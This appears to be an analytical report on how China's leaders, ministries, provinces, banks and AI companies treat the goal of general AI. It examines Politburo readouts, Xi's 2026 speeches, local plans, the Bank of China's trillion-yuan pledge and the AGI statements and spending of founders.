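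The readout's title includes the phrase 突出应用导向, an instruction to officials to give prominence to applications. Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, concludes in the same forum that Chinese leaders think they can win the competition with the United States through adoption, without racing to AGI. As evidence, Loke cites the government's decision after ChatGPT's release to widen access to computing power and data instead of concentrating resources on a few AGI companies. Johanna Costigan thinks the leadership tacitly supports AGI as long as it is economically useful and has basic safety mechanisms.

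These readings differ less than they seem to. Xi said that China needs breakthroughs in basic theory to lead, so an emphasis on applications does not rule out long-range research. But it does affect which research gets support. A company that wants to build AGI can satisfy officials by selling useful models along the way. A university group with an unproven theory of general intelligence and no industrial partner will find it harder to justify its work, even though that work might eventually matter more for AGI.

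### How much a readout leaves out

The absence of AGI from the 2025 readout is limited evidence of what was said, because readouts can omit details. A later session, held on 30 January 2026 on future industries, allows a rare comparison because the Party journal *Qiushi* published Xi's speech several months afterwards. In the readout, which appears in CSIS's *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo*, Xi asks officials to guard against "related risks". In the full Chinese text, he lists these as loss of control over technology, breakdowns in ethics and misuse of data.

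The published speech also lists priorities that the readout omits. Xi (2026), in *Forward-Looking Planning and Development of Future Industries*, names quantum technology, biomanufacturing, hydrogen and fusion energy, brain-computer interfaces, embodied AI and sixth-generation mobile networks as the main directions for the five-year plan. Xi wants officials to start with what is easier and nearer, and to stop local governments from following fashions and "burning money". The full text does not mention AGI. Xi does ask officials to explore several technical routes in frontier technology and make timely adjustments, which resembles the line on AGI that the legislature approved six weeks later. But the instruction to start with easier and nearer work counts against AGI, which is difficult and distant.

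Readouts therefore omit important details, and Xi may have said something about AGI in April 2025 that nobody has published. The January speech makes this somewhat less likely, because it was an obvious occasion to discuss AGI and Xi did not mention it.

### From the Politburo to the ministry

A study session reaches the rest of the system partly as reading material. In May 2025, the Beijing Institute of Technology (2025) put the AI session on its required reading list for all staff and students, alongside the regular Politburo meeting on the economy held the same day. Gao's article about strong AI was on the optional list. Together, the readings contained an instruction to emphasise applications and a claim that human-level AI was on its way, with no official explanation of how the two fit together.

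A study session leaves each ministry to decide what work should follow. In April, Xi asked for AI that industry could use, but the readout did not mention large models. The industry ministry decided that this meant large models in factories, which suited its responsibility for manufacturing, and in June 2025 it told its units to coordinate general-purpose and industry-specific models. The science ministry could have drawn a research programme from the same speech's passage on basic theory.

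Other parts of the speech reappeared in later policy with little change. Chen and Gu (2026), in *China advances global AI governance on all fronts*, point out that the State Council's AI Plus opinions called for systems of technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Xi had used almost exactly the same wording four months earlier. A specific request can therefore pass through the bureaucracy intact. Leaders have made no comparably specific request about AGI, so lower officials have had no such wording to repeat.

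### What founders gain from meeting leaders

Within weeks of DeepSeek's breakthrough in early 2025, its founder Liang Wenfeng met Premier Li Qiang and Xi, according to ChinaTalk. The meeting with Li reportedly dealt with the government work report, which Li delivered in March. DeepSeek's stated goal is AGI, so the report is a rough test of whether that goal had influenced the government's goals.

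The finished report shows little sign of it. Li promised to continue AI Plus, which was already in the previous year's report, and called for wide use of large models and for AI-enabled phones and computers. ChinaTalk's sceptic remarks that if Liang hoped to persuade Li to push for AGI, he seems to have failed. That is a fair reading, but nobody outside the room knows what Liang asked for. DeepSeek might have preferred more chips or lighter regulation to a mention of AGI.

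The meeting with Xi was a larger event for private companies, and the seating attracted as much attention as the speeches. The best seats went to hardware companies, including Huawei, Xiaomi and the carmaker BYD. The believer in ChinaTalk's debate answers that Huawei designs China's AI chips, so its seat could reflect the importance of AI. It could equally reflect Huawei's phones, its telecoms equipment or its resistance to American sanctions. Most observers could agree that the meeting signalled the end of the government's crackdown on technology companies. That was valuable to all private technology companies, including DeepSeek, whether or not they were interested in AGI.

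Jack Ma's experience shows that such favour may not last. In 2013 Li Keqiang, then the premier, invited the Alibaba founder to exclusive symposiums and praised the company for creating jobs. Regulators later made Alibaba a target of the crackdown. A meeting with a leader creates no budget or office that would outlast a change in the leader's priorities, and it may bring a founder closer scrutiny from regulators.

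Ma's case is weaker evidence about how long state support for a technology lasts. Alibaba survived the crackdown and is now among the Chinese companies that say they are aiming for AGI. The state can fall out with a founder and remain interested in the founder's industry, so Liang's standing with Xi, good or bad, is a poor measure of China's commitment to AGI.

### Xi's two speeches of July 2026

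Xi addressed the national science conference in Beijing on 8 July 2026. He put AI first among the frontier fields in which China should organise major projects, followed by quantum technology and the life sciences, then chips and advanced manufacturing, and then the deep sea, deep space and the deep earth. In one sentence of a passage about innovation in general, he said AI rests on theoretical breakthroughs in neuroscience, cognitive science, computing and mathematics. This is a wider scientific base than most companies rely on when they train larger language models, and it leaves room for brain-inspired research of the kind in the five-year plan. Xi did not connect it to general or human-level AI.

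Several of the speech's other demands would hinder an expensive and speculative AGI project. Tracking People's Daily's *Xi's 6-Point Agenda for China's Science & Technology Advancement* translates Xi as saying that research "must emphasise an application-oriented approach". Xi welcomed the rise in research and development spending to 2.8% of GDP in 2025, above the average for the OECD group of mostly rich countries for the first time. But Xinhua's *Xi calls for advancing Chinese modernization through sci-tech innovation* (2026) also reports complaints about waste and duplicated investment, and Xi again warned regions not to chase fashionable topics. However, he also asked for steadier long-term support for researchers, which any serious attempt at AGI would need.

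The call for major projects is the part of the speech most worth following, because it covers both original research and work on core technologies, and a national AGI project would fit under it as worded. Xi did not say what the AI projects would be, how much they would cost or who would lead them. Ding Xuexiang addressed the academicians soon afterwards and, according to gov.cn, the central government's website, called for AI to be used more widely and to speed up scientific discovery. That treats AI more as a tool for other sciences than as a research goal.

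Nine days after the science conference, Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai. In DigiChina's forum on the event, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies calls this one of his most significant public interventions on AI. Xi had never appeared at the conference in person before, and outsiders had known his fullest remarks on AI only from summaries of study sessions.

In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026), delivered in Shanghai, Xi asked how people should "get along with thinking machines" and said that AI must always remain under human control. He also called for measures to prevent "loss of control", which Arcesati identifies as his first known use of the phrase about AI specifically. The believer in ChinaTalk's debate had argued that worrying about the extreme risks of AI makes sense only for people who think very advanced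 AI is possible. By that reasoning, the speech would show that Xi now takes very advanced AI seriously.

Concern about AI causing great harm does not by itself show that China's leaders expect human-level AI. An AI agent with access to a power grid or a payment system could do great harm while falling far short of human level, and agents were a main theme of that year's conference. Arcesati finds it unclear whether China's leaders share the international safety community's concerns about the aims of advanced systems. Xi said AI should be "a trusted tool for humanity", which could describe either a powerful general system or a factory robot.

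Xi's firm promises in Shanghai were about access to AI. Over five years, China will offer developing countries 5,000 places in training programmes and seminars, set up application centres with six regional and international groups, including the African Union and BRICS, and help 30 countries use an AI system for weather warnings.

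## How ministries and local governments turn central wording into programmes

Within about six months of the Politburo's sentence on 通用人工智能 in April 2023, the industry ministry had issued a list of technical tasks and the eastern province of Anhui had a three-year plan with subsidies for computing. Both focused mainly on large models and their uses. Local programmes included much less research on other routes to AGI, and some included none.

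### The industry ministry's call of 2023

In September 2023 the industry ministry invited bids for work in four "future industries": the metaverse, humanoid robots, brain-computer interfaces and general AI. The call covered 52 tasks, according to MERICS's *China's competition-based research model + Tax benefits for chips and machinery*. The ministry used a method known as 揭榜挂帅, in which officials publish a list of problems and teams compete for government support to solve them by a deadline, in this case 2025.

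The ministry's notice, *关于组织开展2023年未来产业创新任务揭榜挂帅工作的通知* (2023), required applicants to have a nomination, usually from their province. Each province could nominate up to 15 projects per field, so the 31 provincial-level governments could put forward 465 for general AI alone. The ministry told them to prefer projects with good commercial prospects and a strong effect on the rest of their industry, which probably excluded much speculative research before the ministry saw it. MERICS questioned whether the competition would help new applicants or become another way to subsidise well-connected companies.

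The ministry's task list for general AI has twelve entries. Four cover foundations (chips, computing clusters, data sets and risk-control software), four cover large models for language, speech, vision and combinations of these, and four cover uses in manufacturing, public services, science and information security. The targets include speech models that handle more than 20 languages and deployment in at least ten manufacturing companies, but none is measured against human ability. On the application form, applicants also report their revenue from general AI in the previous year, which makes sense only if companies already sell general AI.

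The target for computing clusters was at least 1,024 AI chips by 2025. The sceptic in ChinaTalk's debate called this a rounding error next to American clusters, some of which had about a hundred times as many. But the target was only a minimum. The ministry wanted a cluster to exceed 500 petaflops (a petaflop is 1,000 teraflops, or a million billion calculations per second). On the same list, it asked for a training chip that could reach at least 500 teraflops, and 1,024 of those would provide 512 petaflops. The ministry therefore appears to have sized the cluster around a chip that applicants had yet to develop, to test whether Chinese chips, networks and software could work together.

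The figure therefore shows that the ministry was not trying to reach AGI by building the largest possible cluster. It is much weaker evidence of what Chinese companies would build with their own money, or of what the state would want once domestic chips worked well in large numbers.

The ministry's next call set targets for 2027. Its title, *2025年人工智能产业及赋能新型工业化创新任务揭榜挂帅申报指南*, refers to the AI industry and "new industrialisation" but does not mention general AI. The ministry now wanted training chips with at least 90% of the computing performance of leading international ones. It was also concerned with how well operators used their chips, as well as how many they could connect, and set a goal of 80% utilisation for clusters that run finished models.

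### Why officials repeat the wording

Besides the better chance of promotion that Sheehan describes, some provinces also offer officials rewards. In its 2023–2025 plan for general AI (Xuancheng Science and Technology Bureau, *安徽省通用人工智能创新发展三年行动计划（2023—2025年）*, 2023), Anhui required its working groups to report progress every month and promised to publicly commend people and offices that did well. Cities, counties and industrial parks could also win the title of general AI demonstration area.

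Local governments also compete for companies, and a province that ignored the new term would have had less to offer them. In 2023 Beijing's city government planned to subsidise computing for developers of large models, and Heide infers that teams based in the city would have had priority. Anhui set aside 10% of its planned computing capacity to attract new Chinese chip and computing companies.

Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh's *Development of New Generation of Artificial Intelligence in China* (*Journal of Contemporary China*, 2024) provides the best evidence on what happens to central goals as they pass to lower levels of government. The researchers collected 580 provincial policy documents on AI from 2017 to 2022 and identified the long-term plans that cite the State Council's 2017 AI plan. They counted key terms, compared output targets, and used fuzzy-set qualitative comparative analysis,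 a method for small numbers of cases, to see which combinations of wealth, political authority, company strength and university strength were associated with faster or more extensive policymaking.

The provinces wrote about AI mainly as a source of local growth, with less emphasis than the State Council on international competition and national security. The State Council's single plan mentioned international competition 14 times and national security eight times, while all the provincial plans together mentioned competition 11 times and security four times. Anhui gave other provinces' AI plans as a main reason for having its own. The provinces also paid far less attention to basic theory, which the State Council had made a priority. If they treat AGI the same way, the basic research that matters most for it is the part of a central goal they are least likely to copy.

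Provinces were more ambitious about output. Their targets for the core AI industry in 2020 added up to 432 billion yuan, against a national target of 150 billion. The comparison is rough, because 190 billion of the total is the researchers' estimate for four places that had set targets only for later years, including Beijing, whose plan dates from 2023. Another 100 billion is Shanghai's target for a differently defined industry. But the other eight provinces' targets totalled 142 billion, almost the whole national target, so the conclusion that provinces aimed high still holds.

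The findings on speed are less reliable. Khanal and colleagues list Anhui among the fast adopters, but in their table it took 623 days, ranking 18th of the 24 provinces that issued a plan. They suggest that some provinces "copy and paste" central policy to show loyalty, while richer ones take longer and adapt it. This is plausible, and Beijing's almost six years fits the pattern, but they did not measure how much text the provinces copied.

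### Beijing's institute and its 2023 measures

The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, the local body with the strongest claim to be doing AGI research, predates the Politburo's statement. Zhu Songchun, a computer vision researcher, returned from the University of California, Los Angeles, in September 2020 to found it, with backing from the city government and two national ministries. According to the Jamestown Foundation, its task is basic research on agents with the core cognitive abilities of humans, which is close to AGI in the strong sense.

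The institute has since acquired students and a national role. Its July 2026 brochure lists special AGI classes at Peking and Tsinghua universities from 2021 and a state key laboratory, founded jointly with Peking University in 2023. In 2024 the institute presented Tong Tong, an AI agent in the form of a little girl, as the world's first general intelligent agent. The city included Tong Tong in its annual work report. The classes and the laboratory are better evidence of commitment than Tong Tong, because closing them would cause a visible loss.

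Beijing's 21 measures of May 2023 are balanced differently. According to the official English summary (Beijing Municipal Government, 2023), one measure covers new paths to AGI, including basic theory, general agents, embodied systems and brain-inspired intelligence. Six cover applications in government services, medicine, science, finance, autonomous driving and city management. The rest cover computing, data, tools for large models and regulation. Self-driving cars were an established use of AI well before 2023, so calling them an application of "AGI technologies" looks like relabelling.

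The measures belonged to a wider city plan that ended in 2025. The plan's target was a core AI industry of 300 billion yuan, according to Jin (2023), in *Beijing, Shanghai, and Shenzhen Bring Out Policies to Support AI Sector*. China Daily reported that the city passed that figure a year early, with 350 billion yuan in 2024. However, most of that output could have come from products unrelated to AGI.

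The term then disappeared from the titles of the city's main AI policies, which from 2024 named adoption, industry and agents instead. In 2024 three city agencies issued a *Beijing Municipal Action Plan to Promote “AI+” (2024-2025)*, in CSET's translation, partly to carry out the AGI measures. Its goals for the end of 2025 included three to five foundation models, 100 industry models and 1,000 successful industry cases, according to Wang (2026). The next plan, of January 2026, aims to take the core AI industry past 1 trillion yuan within two years, according to Xinhua's *Beijing targets trillion-yuan AI industry within two years under new action plan* (2026). In July 2026 the city issued measures on AI agents. Beijing remained interested in AI throughout this change in wording, and in 2025 it added 38,000 petaflops of computing power, more than doubling its capacity.

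### Anhui, Inner Mongolia and Shanghai

Anhui kept the name in its plan for 2023 to 2025, which aimed to make the province one of the first to enter the "era of general AI". One item supports brain-inspired, embodied and symbolic approaches, in which the province hoped to lead international research. Most of the rest of the plan covers one general large model, industry models built on it, and uses for both in fields from healthcare and policing to attracting investment.

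Hong (2025), in *2025全国通用人工智能创新应用大赛圆满收官*, reports that Anhui had paid out 308 million yuan under the two versions of its supporting policy by December 2025, as the plan period ended. The province also hosts a national general AI contest. More than 1,300 teams have entered since the contest moved to Anhui, over 80% of them from outside the province, and more than 20 contest projects went into use there in two years. The 2025 contest had tracks on tourism, manufacturing and the metaverse.

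The second version of the policy, from August 2025, still has "general AI" in its title. Under it, the province pays 20% of the development cost of selected applications, up to 1 million yuan, according to Taibo Network's *Anhui Province issues Several Policies for Building a High Ground for Innovation* (2025). The province's 2025 list of AI application projects, *2025年度安徽省人工智能场景创新项目榜单*, includes a 9.8 million yuan project to sort medicinal herbs by machine and a 57 million yuan upgrade of an open-cast mine, neither of which is AGI research. The label is a poor guide to the work in Beijing too, where the city's institute continued basic research after the city dropped the term from its policy titles.

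In Inner Mongolia, the general AI label helped to promote a region known for data centres. Khanal and colleagues found no provincial AI plan there as of May 2023. That December, the city of Ulanqab hosted a general AI contest with more than 120 companies and opened a centre for combining general AI with industry. Jamestown cites the contest as part of the momentum behind AGI, but reports no research results, only the attendance and the centre's opening.

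Shanghai's April 2025 call for bids was closer to a research agenda. It covered embodied, scientific, spatial, swarm and brain-inspired intelligence, which the city treated as branches of general AI. In its review of 2025, Shanghai's science and technology commission reported work in two of these fields, embodied AI and AI for science, along with 137 registered large models. Work in both fields was therefore continuing at the end of the year, but the review does not show that the call led to it.

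### Local plans after the 2026 national plan

Provinces do not always wait for the national vote before adopting their five-year plans. Beijing's legislature approved the city's plan on 29 January 2026, about six weeks before the National People's Congress met to vote on the national one. The city cites the Central Committee's October proposal as the plan's basis. That proposal apparently left out AGI, so a province on the same timetable had no AGI wording to copy from a published national document and had to take it later from plans for particular fields.

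Chongqing's AI plan of July 2026 is one of these, and it has more on AGI than the national plan. The city assigns the work to its own general AI institute. It describes the goal as technology that can generalise across fields, learn and evolve by itself, and make decisions driven by values. This is more demanding than "AI that can do several things", though it still makes no comparison with people. The city also wants research on connecting clusters of 100,000 chips. But in the same passage as the definition, it asks the institute to apply its technology in emergency services, healthcare, education and transport.

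The plan's 13 indicators give a better idea of what officials will have to answer for, and none of them measures progress towards AGI. Only two are binding, and both concern control of content. They limit illegal information to 5% of training data and require at least 90% of what models generate to pass inspection. Chongqing took its 90% uptake target from national policy but left the 2025 starting figure blank. The city has promised a mid-term evaluation, but progress on that target will be hard to measure unless someone supplies a baseline.

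### Duplicated projects and idle chips

Local governments have set many separate targets for computing power. Hunan province aims to have 5,250 petaflops and an AI industry worth more than 120 billion yuan by 2027, according to Taibo Network's *The Implementation Plan for Implementing the State Council's "Artificial Intelligence+" Action* (2025). Liaoning's targets for the same year are similar, at more than 5,000 petaflops and 100 billion yuan, as Taibo Network's *Liaoning* (2025) reports. Xuchang, a city in Henan province, is aiming for 2,000 petaflops by 2030. Pursuing these targets separately spreads scarce chips over many sites, though this is not necessarily wasteful, because each place may have its own users.

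ChinaTalk's sceptic complained of idle clusters without giving a utilisation rate, but official policy suggests that the problem is real. Besides setting an 80% utilisation goal, the industry ministry asked in its 2025 call for a platform that could pool computing power and direct jobs to it. Anhui had already assigned the city of Wuhu to schedule computing for the whole province, and offered subsidies to users. Officials are now duplicating these platforms too, with Beijing, Shanghai, Chongqing and even Shijingshan, a single district of Beijing, each having or planning one.

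Scheduling can help a hospital or a small company find spare capacity. It does much less for anyone training a very large model, because the chips in a training run must exchange data constantly over very fast links, so ten clusters of 1,000 chips in ten cities are a poor substitute for one cluster of 10,000. If AGI depends on very large training runs, local competition for computing centres may have delayed it by using up chips that a central project could have put in one place.

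### Local trials as a way to learn

There is a good case for tolerating some of this waste, as Sheehan argued about the response to the 2017 plan. *China Wants to Integrate AI Into 90 Percent of Its Economy* (Singer, 2025) describes the same pattern in internet services in the 2010s, when many local and private projects failed but enough succeeded for the economy to grow. AI Plus entered central policy after almost a decade of local experiments, according to *‘AI +’ Initiatives Multiply After Years of Experimentation* (Hope, 2025). Similarly, the Beijing institute had local backing for about three years before it gained a state key laboratory. The ministry's interest in utilisation suggests that central officials notice what goes wrong.

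Singer doubts that this approach will work as well for AI, because the core technology of delivery apps already worked when companies began to spread them, while a hospital AI system may need years of development. Xinhua's *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026) reports that many earlier AI applications remained at the sample stage. In the same article, the economist Zhu Keli warns against rushing to follow the trend.

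Trials are even less informative about AGI. A mine can compare its accidents and costs before and after it installs an AI system. An institute that has worked on brain-inspired AI for five years without a breakthrough may have chosen the wrong approach or may need longer, and monthly progress reports will not show which. Backing several approaches is still sensible while nobody knows which will work, but the local programmes overlap too much for that purpose, because Beijing, Anhui and Shanghai all chose embodied and brain-inspired AI as alternatives to large language models.

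## From investment pledges to money spent on AGI

Training a very large model costs far more than a city's subsidy programme can pay. The larger sums in Chinese AI come from state banks, state-backed funds and the companies themselves, and most are announced as a single headline figure. The Bank of China pledged 1 trillion yuan to the AI industry in January 2025. DeepSeek raised a little over 150 billion yuan in two rounds in 2026, which will probably pay for more AGI research than the bank's pledge.

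### From an announced sum to a research budget

A reader has to reduce a headline figure several times to learn anything about AGI from it. The easiest adjustment is to divide a multi-year pledge by its number of years. The type of financing matters more, because a total that combines different types is not an amount that anyone plans to spend. Researchers don't have to repay grants. Investors who buy shares in a company may wait many years for a profit, and they lose their money if the company fails. Borrowers have to repay loans with interest, so they need income from something other than an unfinished research project. Some pledges also count bonds, which other investors may fund, and insurance, which pays out only if something goes wrong.

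Estimating spending on AGI also requires knowing how much the bank or fund has paid out, how much of that went to AI, and how much of the AI money went to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. This last figure is an imperfect measure of spending on AGI research because frontier developers also spend money on sales and customer support, and some Chinese researchers pursue AGI through robotics or brain science. But most of the Chinese companies that say they want AGI are trying to reach it through large models, so spending on frontier models is the best rough measure.

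Few published figures show how much money has been spent on AGI. The Export-Import Bank of China, a state bank, issued more than 730 billion yuan of technology loans in 2025, according to Xinhua's *China EximBank issues over 730 bln yuan in technology loans in 2025* (2026). This figure is better than a pledge because it specifies the year and type of financing, and the bank has already issued the loans. But the total combines AI with brain-computer interfaces, humanoid robots and high-end instruments, so AI's share could be large or very small.

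### The Bank of China's trillion yuan

The Bank of China is a state-owned commercial bank, not the central bank. It announced its AI plan in the same month that DeepSeek's success unsettled American technology shares, and some foreign coverage presented the two together. Wccftech's *As DeepSeek Rocks the Western Tech Moat, China Pledges 1 Trillion Yuan* described the plan as new funding from China. The article quotes the bank as promising "comprehensive financial support" of at least 1 trillion yuan over five years to companies and other organizations throughout the AI industry chain. According to ChinaTalk, that support could take the form of equity, loans, bonds, insurance or leasing.

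The launch had strong political backing. Officials from the NDRC, the science ministry and the industry ministry attended, and the head of the AI company Zhipu was a co-chair. The bank's chairman, Ge Haijiao, called large models "a strategic pillar for ensuring national security". ChinaTalk's believer sees all this as clear evidence of commitment.

The pledge of one trillion yuan over five years comes to 200 billion a year, or about $28 billion at the exchange rate of the time. China's six largest state-owned commercial banks together made more than 9.4 trillion yuan of new loans in 2025, according to Jiang Xueqing's *Trillions in credit flow to back quality growth* (2026), so the annual amount equals about 2% of the group's new lending that year. A bank of this size could probably meet the pledge without giving up much else, which makes it weak evidence of commitment.

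At the end of June 2026, Bank of China was serving more than 5,200 core companies in the AI industry chain, with a credit balance of over 640 billion yuan, according to *“十五五”开局之年交出稳进提质答卷* (2026), an account of the half-year results by the Shenzhen news site 深圳新闻网. On 21 October, the bank's chairman, Ge Haijiao, told a conference in Beijing that it had "injected" more than 660 billion yuan into such companies, as the financial site 金融界 reported in *中国银行董事长葛海蛟：中行累计为20万家企业提供科技贷款支持* (2026).

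The June figure is a credit balance, the amount of credit outstanding on one day. It includes whatever customers had borrowed before the pledge and can include guarantees as well as loans, so it does not show that the bank delivered two-thirds of its pledge in under two years. In its 2024 results, the Bank of China reported 2.47 trillion yuan of loans to "strategic emerging industries", up 26% in a year, and many companies in the AI chain were probably among those borrowers before the pledge.

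The pace of lending supports this suspicion. At 200 billion yuan a year, the bank would have provided about 300 billion by the end of June 2026. If the whole 640 billion were new, it would have been lending at more than twice the promised rate. Yet between the end of June and Ge's speech, the reported total rose by only roughly 20 billion yuan, or 60 to 70 billion a year. This comparison is rough, because both totals are rounded and the bank may have lent a good deal more while other customers repaid their loans. Still, it seems unlikely that the bank had lent all 640 billion yuan since January 2025. The amount it has paid out under the pledge is therefore unknown, and is probably well below the figure in Ge's speech.

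### Where the bank's credit goes

The bank supports a very wide range of companies. ChinaTalk's sceptic lists chips, data and algorithms, together with AI's uses in robotics, low-altitude aviation, biomanufacturing and new materials. The bank's 640 billion yuan of credit to 5,200 companies averages about 123 million yuan (some $18 million) each, though the true distribution must be very uneven. Only a small group of Chinese companies trains frontier models, so nearly all of the 5,200 must be doing something else, such as making components, running data centres or selling applications.

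Bank of China has backed some companies that matter to frontier research. It provided equity, syndicated loans and underwriting to Moore Threads and Biren, two AI chip designers, before they went public, according to 财新网's *中国银行 2026 年中期业绩观察* (2026), a sponsored article based on the bank's own data. Better domestic chips would help anyone training large models in China, but they would also help hospitals and carmakers, and Beijing would want them even if it had no interest in AGI.

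Equity suits speculative research better than loans do, but the equity investments that the Bank of China publicises are small. It reports investing over 100 million yuan each in Galbot, a robotics company, and Origin Quantum, which makes quantum computers. A stake of that size is about one six-thousandth of the bank's AI credit. It could keep a start-up's laboratory open for a while, but would cover little of the cost of a frontier model.

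ChinaTalk's sceptic expects state banks to avoid risky research because they prefer mature technologies. In the sponsored article, though, the bank says it lends on the strength of a company's technology and industry, with less weight on collateral and past accounts. This is a real change for companies that own little property. The bank also works with a state insurer to share the risks of pilot production, the stage between the laboratory and the factory. But the insurance covers risks such as damaged equipment and product liability, and only for technologies already close to production. It would not help a laboratory whose theory of general intelligence turned out to be wrong. The bank also reports that only 1.22% of its loans are non-performing, meaning that the borrowers have fallen seriously behind or are unlikely to repay. A lender with so few bad loans cannot be making many that depend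 on a scientific breakthrough.

Computing power is the part of the bank's work most likely to help frontier research. At the 2025 launch, Ge named computing centres in China's eight designated hubs as a priority, and ChinaTalk's believer takes this as a sign that much of the money will go into concentrated infrastructure. In September 2026, the bank and its partners, including the three big telecoms operators, promised the computing industry at least 300 billion yuan between 2026 and 2030, according to Yicai's *中国银行启动“一网三融”算力金融生态共建行动* (2026). The industry ministry and the central bank guided the project.

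The plan is to support at least 100 major computing centres and more than 3,000 companies that use them. Even if all 300 billion yuan went to 100 centres, each would get an average of 3 billion. This is the dispersed pattern that ChinaTalk's sceptic complained of, and it favours running finished models over training a very large one. Yicai puts new direct investment in China's computing network at 4 trillion yuan over the same five years, so the bank and its partners would be financing a modest part of the expansion. It is unclear whether the 300 billion yuan is additional to the trillion pledged in 2025 or includes some of it, so adding the two pledges could count some loans twice.

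In May 2026 the bank also promised at least 1 trillion yuan to biomedicine by 2030, according to the Shanghai government's *Bank of China unveils 1 trillion yuan biomedicine support plan in Shanghai* (2026). It has a similar plan for commercial space companies. AI was the first industry to get this treatment, which suggests some priority. But biomedicine was promised the same amount sixteen months later, so the trillion yuan is better understood as a standard amount of support for a favoured industry than as a measure of what leaders think AI could become.

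Even if a tenth of the 640 billion yuan had gone to companies training frontier models, which is a generous guess, they would have received 64 billion yuan. That is considerably less than DeepSeek raised in October 2026 alone, and the companies would have to repay most of it.

### The megaproject of 2017

An earlier programme, the national "AI megaproject" that came out of the State Council's 2017 AI plan, had much less money. According to the sceptic in a ChinaTalk debate, it spent about $300 million. The money went to dozens of small research projects, and the programme produced no large national laboratory or computing cluster. The believer in the debate does not dispute this account.

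DeepSeek's first funding round in 2026 was about 25 times as large as this sum. Some of that difference is due to timing, because the largest AI models of 2017 were far cheaper to train than today's, and a few million dollars could support a competitive research group. The megaproject's money was also for research, so it was closer to AGI research than most of the Bank of China's pledge, although the pledge's headline figure is more than 450 times as large.

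The megaproject spread its resources across many small projects. Such projects let a ministry satisfy many universities at once, but they cannot produce a system that needs thousands of chips and a large team for several years. The label "megaproject" is therefore weak evidence that the state is prepared to concentrate resources on one technical goal. Xi's call in July 2026 for major projects in AI does not settle whether it is, and the number of recipients will be as informative as the total budget.

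### What the companies say they want

The clearest statements about AGI in China come from company founders. ChinaTalk collected several in early 2025, and their companies have since become much more valuable. The valuations below come from *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Ben Jiang and Wency Chen, 2026) and are based on share prices for the two listed companies and funding rounds for the others.

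| Company | What its founder has said about AGI | Value in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | Tang Jie: the company should "plan for AGI based on large models" and aim to lead the world | $95 billion |
| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng: AGI is the company's destination | $59 billion |
| Moonshot | Yang Zhilin: AGI is "the only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years" | $30 billion |
| MiniMax | Yan Junjie: the road to AGI is like the Long March | $18 billion |

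Founders have reasons to talk this way whatever they believe, because an ambitious goal attracts researchers and makes a company with small revenues easier to value highly. Liang's private remarks are better evidence of what he believes than the public slogans. At an online meeting in May 2026, according to a source quoted by Jiang and Chen, Liang told investors that DeepSeek wanted to do anything relevant to making its models more intelligent and had no interest in anything else. Saying this was risky, because the investors were about to put in money and may have wanted a profit.

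Other Chinese executives are less convinced. Robin Li of Baidu, which runs China's main search engine, has said today's best AI is far from AGI and nobody yet knows how to get there. The start-up 01.AI, founded by the investor Kai-Fu Lee, has moved away from building its own foundation models. For *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) interviewed a dozen specialists and found opinion shifting. Martin Chorzempa told Thompson that Chinese companies take AGI more seriously than most people believe, and that some now discuss recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, on calls with shareholders, though he described this as an outlier's view.

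Chorzempa added that Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers that can let American companies solve the hard problems of safety and security and then build on the results. If so, their low spending relative to American rivals would partly reflect this strategy and would be a poorer measure of how much they want AGI.

Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab argues, in an essay that Thompson quotes, that Chinese scientists tend to expect human-level AI to emerge gradually, through robots that learn from the physical world, whereas Americans more often imagine a rapid advance in software. On this view, some spending on robotics is also spending on AGI, although ChinaTalk's sceptic treats robotics as a distraction that dilutes the Bank of China's pledge. Most robotics spending still falls outside AGI, since a company can sell a warehouse robot without any theory of general intelligence.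 But an estimate that includes only large language models will miss part of what Chinese researchers regard as the route to AGI.

### How much the companies spend

Alibaba, which owns China's largest cloud-computing business, has the most definite spending plan. In February 2025 it committed more than 380 billion yuan, about $52 billion, to cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. ChinaTalk reports that this is more than the company had invested in the previous decade. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI the company's ultimate goal. He argued that because wages make up about half of the world's economic output, a system that could do most human work would create the largest industry in the world.

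Wu's argument explains why a company might want AGI without any encouragement from the state. But not all of the 380 billion yuan counts as AGI spending, because the same data centres store customers' files, run online shops and serve finished models to businesses. Alibaba could recover most of the cost even if AGI never arrived, which makes the plan less risky than investing in AGI alone, and probably more durable.

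Alibaba's plan comes to about $17.5 billion a year. Three American companies together invested nearly twelve times that amount in 2024: Amazon $77.8 billion, Microsoft $75.6 billion and Google $52.6 billion. These totals cover all capital spending, including Amazon's warehouses, and are now two years old. In September 2026, Thompson still described China as significantly behind the United States in computing power and data-centre construction.

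ChinaTalk also compared the Bank of China's $28 billion a year with the $100 billion a year planned for Stargate, an American project to build data centres for OpenAI. The comparison shows that Stargate was the more ambitious announcement and the more closely tied to AGI. But Stargate's figure was also an intention, so anyone who discounts the Chinese pledge because it is unspent should discount the American one too.

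Chinese companies are now at least planning large clusters. Yicai reported in August 2026 that companies from Shanghai and neighbouring Jiangsu province planned a computing centre on the scale of 100,000 chips, a size nobody in China was building in early 2025. The project's total budget of 7 billion yuan also has to cover a robotics park. Even if the computing centre took all of it, that would be 70,000 yuan, or roughly $10,000, for each chip and its share of the building, network and power supply. That seems too little for advanced chips, so the companies will probably need cheaper ones or more money to reach the planned size.

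### DeepSeek's two rounds of 2026

For its first three years, DeepSeek took no outside investment and relied on money Liang had made in quantitative trading. Liang had complained that Chinese investors wanted quick returns and hesitated to back real innovation. ChinaTalk's sceptic went further, arguing in early 2025 that no investor in China was willing to bet heavily on AGI. The sceptic contrasted the $1 billion Moonshot had raised from Alibaba with the $14 billion Microsoft had put into OpenAI.

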